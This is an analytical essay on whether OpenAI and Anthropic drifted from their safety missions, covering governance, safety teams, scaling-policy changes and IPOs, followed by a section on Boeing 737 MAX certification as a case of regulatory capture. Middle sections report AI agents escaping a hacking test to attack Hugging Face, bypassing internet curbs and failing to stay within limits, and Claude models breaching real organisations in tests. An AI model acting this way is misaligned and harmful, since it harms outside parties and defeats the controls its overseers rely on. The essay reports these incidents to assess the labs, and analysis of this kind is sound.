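In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" partnership, OpenAI LP, under the charity's control. Investors could earn a return up to a limit (100 times their money for the first round), and anything above that would go to the charity. OpenAI said in its tax return for 2020 that the partnership existed to raise money quickly for computing and talent. OpenAI's California filing for the same year records that the charity had contributed tangible and intangible assets to the partnership. The filing also shows that, to protect its purpose, OpenAI went as far as giving the partnership no duty to make a profit and advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

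| Date | Change | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Charity | $13.8 million of revenue in 2016, almost all donated |
| March 2019 | Capped-profit company under the charity | Microsoft invests $1 billion in July |
| November 2023 | Board dismisses Altman, who returns within days | Employees are about to sell shares at a valuation of some $86 billion |
| October 2024 | Investors provide $6.6 billion and expect a new structure | Valuation of $157 billion |
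| October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | Valuation of about $500 billion |

These valuations are weak evidence of whether OpenAI was keeping to its purpose, because investors would pay for a popular product either way, and would pay more once the company removed the cap on their profits.

The charity's accounts show that its own operations shrank after 2018. In 2018 the charity employed 113 people and spent $51.5 million. A copy of the 2021 return at Intellispect lists six employees and revenue of $11,728. By 2024 the charity had one employee and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants.

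The achievements OpenAI listed in its tax returns changed too. Siviq's copy of the return for 2016 lists research papers, a software toolkit, a conference and a new safety team. Later returns mostly report launches, such as GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and a free reasoning model in 2024, though they also mention safety research and charitable grants. A charity that once disclaimed any role in commercial products was now citing them to the tax authority as evidence that it was fulfilling its mission. In response, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Associated Press that useful products, many of them free, are the best way to accomplish that mission.

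### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The charity's board had the formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive for any reason connected with the mission. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was reinstated within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and the charity's tax return for 2023 lists three voting members.

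The evidence only partly supports the common account of the episode as a contest between safety and profit. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board could not judge whether OpenAI was serving its purpose, because it depended on the chief executive for the facts. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

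The board also failed to explain why it had dismissed the chief executive. The dismissal put a valuable share sale at risk, but employees need not have been greedy to side with him, since they knew him and the board's accusation lacked details. Still, the board had used its strongest power and found that it could not prevail against the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of money and computing. Like the Farm Bureau in the Tennessee Valley, Microsoft and the employees held real power in November 2023 without a vote on the board.

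### What the foundation keeps

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the charity would own shares in it but no longer control it. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is registered and based, were already examining the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the non-profit would stay in control. Outsiders with legal powers had forced OpenAI to act against its wishes, which its board had failed to do eighteen months earlier.

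The two attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so Gioino's description of it as ceding 74% control confuses ownership with control. On safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.

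The foundation also became rich. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the October valuation, while the charity's return for 2024 had reported total assets of $14.7 million. If the foundation spends that money well, the restructuring could do a great deal of good that a small research charity could not.

These are real powers, and stronger than those the two-thirds majority of development-minded shareholders exercised at Compartamos. But largely the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors would often have to overrule themselves. The exception is the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board. The foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the company's share price. Holding back a profitable model would leave the foundation less money for its charitable work, and directors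 could sincerely believe that this work was worth more than holding the model back.

### The safety teams

OpenAI made its most specific promise about safety in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

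Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

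The promise was hard to check because it applied to the computing power OpenAI had already secured in July 2023, an amount it did not disclose. As an invented example, if that amount was 100 units, the team was due 20 units over four years. If OpenAI's total then grew to 400 units, it could keep its promise while safety's share of its computing power fell from 20% to 5%. The wording also left open whether the team would get its units early or mostly in the fourth year. OpenAI could have settled its dispute with Leike by publishing how much computing power it used for safety research each year, but it did not.

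In September 2024 OpenAI set up a smaller Mission Alignment team to help staff and the public understand its purpose. It disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its members to other jobs and called the change routine. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team had no authority to stop a release, so its closure is weaker evidence of mission drift than the loss of the computing promise. Still, it was one of the few groups whose job was to keep attention on the official goal, and it lasted about 17 months.

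Closing a team does not prove that its work has stopped. The 2024 return credits OpenAI with new methods for teaching models its safety rules, and researchers inside a product group may have more influence than a separate unit that everyone else ignores. But they usually report to someone with a launch date to meet. NASA's safety staff had been in a similar position.

Other channels for internal criticism were weak. In its return for 2022, OpenAI said it would adopt a whistleblower policy as part of a later governance update, so it did not yet have one in the year it launched ChatGPT. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and OpenAI released former staff from it. So for several years, the people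 best placed to say that OpenAI was drifting had a large financial reason to keep quiet.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk was one of OpenAI's founders and early donors. He resigned as a director in February 2018, according to that year's return. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others, claiming that they had used charitable donations to build a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a profit-making structure in 2017, provided he controlled it, and was now trying to slow a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

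In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

The law sets time limits so that defendants do not have to answer claims after memories have faded and papers have gone missing. The limit usually runs from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong. A verdict of this kind is therefore about what Musk could have known and when. It does not decide whether OpenAI kept faith with its donors, so neither side can fairly claim to have won on that question, and Musk cannot dismiss the verdict as a mere technicality.

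If, as the verdict implies, a founder should have seen the change years before he sued, then it was not well hidden, at least from someone with his knowledge. This is consistent with OpenAI having announced its capped-profit company on its own website. The verdict does not show that the public, or the smaller donors, understood what the company would become.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence in OpenAI's favour is its response to a serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of its AI agents when they broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and outside researchers at METR and Redwood published their own reports. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned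 training run on hold until 28 August.

In September OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools, until it had better safeguards. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that had got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters (September 2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

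A pause costs money and gives competitors time, so it is better evidence of a company's purpose than a mission statement. But a company that cared only about profit might also stop after its software attacked another business, to avoid lawsuits and new laws. Suppose a developer true to its purpose would pause with probability 0.9, and one that had abandoned it with probability 0.6. A pause should then move someone from even odds to 60% confidence that OpenAI was true to its purpose.

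The three decisions also deserve different weight. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the July attack, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. The outside reports are still some evidence in OpenAI's favour, since it could have investigated alone. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of the three, because the warning came from the company's own tests and that model had not yet harmed any outsider. However, OpenAI began to release an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. NASA also stopped to fix its boosters after Challenger, but how it treated other warnings once launches had resumed was more telling.

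### What could count against OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's central defence is that it has changed its means but not its purpose. In a statement Gioino quotes, it says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The argument is that advanced AI needs vast computing power, donors would not pay for it, and a developer that falls behind has little influence over how the technology turns out.

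The argument that OpenAI needed more money than donations could provide is strong. The charity raised about $50 million in 2018, its best year. At that rate, it would have taken about 276 years to raise the $13.8 billion that Microsoft has invested.

But OpenAI needs that much capital only because it decided to build the most advanced systems itself. In 2016 it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", which a research charity might have done by publishing safety methods or testing other developers' models. The tax return for 2021 was the first to make building general-purpose AI the mission. The Charter had already said in 2018 that OpenAI would try to build such systems directly, though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI's defenders can answer that only advising other developers would have changed little, and that safety researchers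 need access to the newest models. They may be right. Building these systems did require the capital, but it is much less clear that OpenAI had to build them to achieve its purpose.

The larger problem is that "benefits all of humanity" rules out very little. OpenAI could use it to justify giving a product away or charging for it to fund research, and releasing a model early so society can adapt or holding it back to prevent harm. If OpenAI can describe every choice as serving the mission, nobody can test its claim to have kept to it, and growth will always look like progress. The company is also heading for a stock market listing, according to the Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026), after which a much larger group of shareholders will be watching its revenue.

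Some parts of OpenAI's record could still count against it. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Refusing to do so would be hard to explain, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival qualified. It would also count against OpenAI if the share of its computing used for safety kept falling while the risks it reported grew.

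The Safety and Security Committee's record would be a more practical test. OpenAI could publish each year how many models the committee reviewed, how many it delayed, and whether management had already agreed to the delays. If the committee never overrules management while serious incidents continue, its power to stop a release will look as ineffective as the old board's power to dismiss the chief executive. If the company accepted even one delay that management had opposed, even though it hurt the business, that would be better evidence for OpenAI than any wording in its tax returns.

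## Anthropic: safety commitments and the stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some added that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had fallen out. Anthropic has since had to raise more money than OpenAI had raised when the founders left, and it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

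### Why commercial success settles so little

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, and the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods worked only on large models, and if large models were dangerous, proving it would probably require large models too. Safety researchers therefore needed a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable systems of the day. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* called this the paradox at the heart of the company.

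The founders also wanted to influence their rivals. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially and by making safety something companies compete on.

Both parts of the plan need money, because frontier models cost far more than donors will give and rivals have little reason to copy a failing company. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, described staying close to the frontier as "perhaps our top priority" for the first phase of work, subject to safety constraints. Amodei has also argued that safety helps sell models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that the world needs the same kind of models to avoid disaster.

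Commercial success is thus part of Anthropic's purpose, so it is nearly useless as evidence that the company still serves the rest of that purpose. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The founders' plan requires revenue like that, but a company that had come to care only about revenue would have it too. Commercial failure would be more informative, because by the founders' reasoning a company far behind the frontier could neither study the worst risks nor influence anyone.

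Anthropic admitted in a 2023 essay that the plan involved a "difficult trade-off", since its research might speed up the technology it feared. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak thought this admission did not go nearly far enough. He pointed out that the essay did not discuss the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that the founders, funders and staff would all face. If Anthropic claimed it would resist these incentives, he wrote, it needed to explain how.

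### The promise to pause

Part of Anthropic's answer was the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023. This was a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

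Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as automated filters | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
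| Help expert teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security against theft |
| Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Log all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research and publish the results with outside review | Make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states, and the developer's own staff, could not use it to cause a catastrophe |

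In the first row, the two columns hardly differ in practice because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most in the last row, where the danger is greatest and Anthropic says that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees".

Anthropic also added duties. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review once the models are capable enough. Some further promises apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

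Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

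People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, says the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader commenting on the piece on the website LessWrong quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its models "if needed". The reader thought it would be "kinda weird" if that silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

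The defence is right about the detailed terms, but a pledge to pause mattered mainly because it might hold when rivals did not pause. Anthropic would hardly need a pledge if every developer were pausing.

Still, Anthropic made the change openly. It announced the new policy, gave reasons and keeps the old versions online, and it says it changed the policy before it had any occasion to change its conduct. But outsiders lost a standard they could hold the company to. Under the old policy, they could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had kept training a model without adequate safeguards, but under the new one the company could cite its rivals as justification for doing so.

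### Could the same reasoning excuse anything?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, attacked the reasoning behind the race. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe nobody else will act responsibly, and so conclude that they must build the technology themselves. Coxon thought that anyone making this gamble should be extraordinarily confident that no better course was available.

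The argument can justify repeated cuts to safety. Suppose a careful developer spends 20% of its computing power on safety and its main rival spends 10%. If the rival cuts its share to 5%, the careful developer can cut its own to 10%, still spend twice the rival's share, and argue as truthfully as before that the world is better off with it in the race. Each time the rival halves its share again, the careful developer can halve its own and still compare favourably.

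To stop this, a developer needs a minimum standard that does not depend on what others do. Version 3.0 has some of these, such as the promise to maintain existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so the policy would not permit every concession. But Anthropic can also lower these standards, and it revises the policy often. It had reached version 3.3 by 26 May, three months after version 3.0. A run of revisions that all loosened the policy would be suspicious, though frequent revision in a young field is not.

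### Who can overrule whom

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. One reason is that the Trust has no power over staff. A spokesperson said the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit also found no such power in the 2026 prospectus.

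The prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, describes five classes of stock. Two have a single share each, with no claim on profits. The Trust holds one, which gives it votes for directors. The founders hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, through a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can outvote every other shareholder on those matters.

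| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing three of the seven directors | The Trust |
| Electing three more | Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| Filling the seventh seat | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |
| Dissolving the Trust | All seven founders, plus a majority vote of the shareholders entitled to vote |
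| Judging whether the company serves its public benefit | The board |

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Trust has four of the seven board seats. Ortutay's more detailed *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) adds that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. If they do, the Trust will need their agreement to fill more than three seats or to remove the seventh director.

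Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, so Anthropic does not need an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a founder and Dario Amodei's sister. The Trust's formal majority has therefore made it easier for a founder to help choose the directors who complete that majority.

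The rule for dissolving the Trust is strict, because one founder who disagreed could save it. It is also worrying, because if all seven agreed, they would already have a majority of the general votes, and employees have shares that carry votes on some special matters. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over a dangerous model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

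Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its public benefit. Delaware law requires the board to report to shareholders on that benefit at least every two years, but the board sets the standards and the law does not require outside verification. This self-evaluation is much less demanding than the World Bank's arrangement, in which separate evaluators review every project.

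These arrangements protect Anthropic's purpose from investors far better than from its founders. A fund manager who wanted faster releases could not vote the founders out, and the prospectus warns buyers that the company may act against their "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Compartamos's new shareholders faced no such limits. But the founders' judgement could also change, and the prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Michels found the same belief among the SPD's leaders and the members who kept re-electing them.

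The founders' special share will eventually expire, after which the Trust should matter more. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion more in a private sale. Nolan reports that the market valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later.

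Each founder held shares worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with at least $4 billion. According to NPR, the company's 5,300 employees together hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each if the figure excludes the founders. If it includes them, the other employees average at most $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day.

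A fall in the share price will now cost almost everyone at Anthropic money, and this is more of a worry than investors giving orders. Tallarita made this point about decisions that are good for safety and bad for profits. The charitable pledges do not remove the incentive to keep the share price up, because a higher price means more money for good causes, as it does at OpenAI's foundation.

Anthropic's suppliers may constrain it more than its shareholders do, because it needs to keep growing to pay them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and cannot cancel most of the contracts. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45–64 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue running at about $67 billion a year.

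However, Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing raised another $107 billion. Its existing models would keep bringing in revenue while a new one was delayed. Amodei said on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position would strengthen the company's resolve. On these figures, Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months, and it would be harder for the company to cite a lack of money if it didn't.

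### Coxon and the break with old allies

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He left before his shares vested, NDTV reported that month, so resigning probably cost him money.

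According to the headline in *Fortune*, he had spent three years at Anthropic, but those years included his time at OpenAI, which he had left for Anthropic only that year. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He had seen too little of Anthropic to know whether its mission had drifted, so his account is much more useful as criticism of the founding plan, which he thinks would be reckless even if the company carried it out faithfully.

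Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. According to Insider.gr, Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade above 10%. He said that Anthropic was doing its best but was not on course to solve alignment for systems far more capable than people.

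His reply counts against the idea that Anthropic is hiding a failure from itself. A senior employee could say in public that the central problem was still unsolved, whereas departing OpenAI staff had once risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. But knowing about a failure helps only if the organisation acts on it. Thiokol's engineers knew about the problem with the O-rings before the Challenger launch, but the company's managers still approved it.

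By the time of the listing, some prominent people in AI safety had openly turned against Anthropic. Many of its first employees had come from that field or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", but he did not say how many. They could have meant that Anthropic had become careless, or that it was careful but ahead of its competitors. Former employees and others familiar with the company gave Nolan more direct evidence of drift, saying that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

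On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Anthropic replied to its critics that it remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre.

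### The evidence against drift

Anthropic has stopped some work for safety reasons. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted cyber evaluations run with outside parties. It had also paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) for several weeks.

These pauses deserve about as much credit as OpenAI's, for much the same reason. Anthropic made them after admitting that its models had broken into real companies' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI paused part of its training in the same month, so Anthropic did not fall behind its main rival by stopping. On 1 September, the day after describing the pauses, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1.

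Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called it reckless to build AI too fast, but thought that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). His promise gives some support to the founders' theory that a leading company can influence the others.

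The essay is weaker evidence of Anthropic's own purpose. A company risks little by saying that everyone should slow down together if the others are unlikely to agree. At the listing Amodei seemed to promise more. He said Anthropic would pace its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He made no exception for competitors, but version 3.0 of the policy does. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making one too, by treating pacing as something the industry must do together.

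Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be better evidence. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and on 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites the court's order. Retaliation implies that Anthropic had done something the department disliked, and a company interested only in revenue would probably have avoided offending such a large buyer. But standing up to the Pentagon may have pleased staff and other customers, and it is weak evidence that Anthropic would slow down its model development.

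### Telling adaptation from drift

Anthropic's defenders can say it has adapted its methods to a race it did not start and cannot stop alone, while its critics can say it has drifted. Most events so far fit both accounts, but their predictions differ in some situations that may well arise.

| Situation | If Anthropic has adapted | If it has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| It doubts that a model is safe, and no rival is slowing down | It delays the model and loses business | It releases the model with a report on why the benefits justify the risk |
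| Rivals adopt the safeguards it recommends | It adopts them too | It finds reasons why its conditional promises do not yet apply |
| It misses a goal on its safety roadmap | It publishes the failure and keeps the goal | It substitutes an easier goal |
| The Trust wants a director whom the founders dislike | The nominating committee consents | The Trust learns to nominate people the founders will accept |
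| Someone asks it to put Amodei's promise at the listing into its policy | It does so, without an exception for competitors | It leaves the promise in a speech |

The second row tests the company's stated reason for dropping the pledge. If rivals' behaviour was really the obstacle, Anthropic should become more cautious when they do. In the fourth row, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the Trust had given up or agreed with the founders, because the board would be quiet in either case.

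The most persuasive evidence would be a costly delay that no competitor matched. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing one in a given year is 30% if Anthropic is faithful to its purpose and 2% if it is not. Someone who started out 50% confident in the company would be 94% confident after such a delay. After a year without one, their confidence would fall only to 42%, since a faithful company might have had no reason to wait. The absence of a delay would become damning only if tests kept producing dangerous results and releases stayed on schedule.

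Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In this one early precedent, the company gave up a possible lead over its rivals. The same choice would cost far more today, because Anthropic was then a small company without listed shares or hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills.

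A new delay would count as evidence of caution only if Anthropic announced the reason when it made the decision and said what test result would end the delay. Otherwise, any company with a late product could claim it was being cautious.

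## Checkers who depend on those they check: Boeing's certification and AI evaluation

An outsider who hears that an AI model passed its safety tests usually cannot repeat them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators check such claims from inside their offices, but the evaluators need the companies' permission to enter, and some receive money from the companies. Inspectors in older industries have often been in a similar position. Critics fear capture, in which a body that should control an industry, or treat it impartially, comes to serve the industry's interests.

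### Three accounts of capture

The simplest account is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors or fix prices. A firm with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists, while each customer loses too little to bother, so politicians tend to supply what the industry asks for. One of his tests used the truck weight limits that US states set in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

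In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators can adopt an industry's views without getting anything in return, and he thought this had happened to bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. People listen more readily to those they identify with, those with higher status and those they meet often. A regulator who respects bankers and moves in their circles may come to believe that what is good for banks is good for the economy. This influence is hard to prove, because a regulator persuaded by a better argument would look much the same.

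Kwak's essay appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who thought people used the word "capture" far too freely. They ask critics to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted to cause this. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should. A regulator can also fail because it is short of staff or somebody lied to it.

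### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own engineers. The agency used to choose these engineers, and they reported to it, but under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

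In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to fit larger engines to its 737. The new engines sat further forward on the wing and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down.

At first, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, after two kinds of measurement had both crossed a limit, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. One sensor on the nose was now enough to trigger it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the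 extension, and agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. The Democratic majority's staff wrote its report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which describes several warnings that stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Some of the Boeing employees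 who represented the FAA knew about the slow reaction in the simulator but did not tell the FAA.

Boeing also had a financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

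Much of this was deception, and a regulator isn't captured just because it has been lied to. But the committee also found cases in which the FAA's own specialists objected to a design and FAA managers sided with Boeing. One concerned how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive an engine breaking apart, and another concerned lightning protection on the 787. These cases come much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the specialists had said what safety required, Boeing had argued against it, and the managers decided in Boeing's favour.

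The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to classify. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer up to 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials may have trusted people they knew well, which is the kind of capture Kwak describes, or they may have honestly misjudged how soon the next accident might come.

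### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily have done the work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The people who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best, and an inspector who only reads their documents may miss things they would notice.

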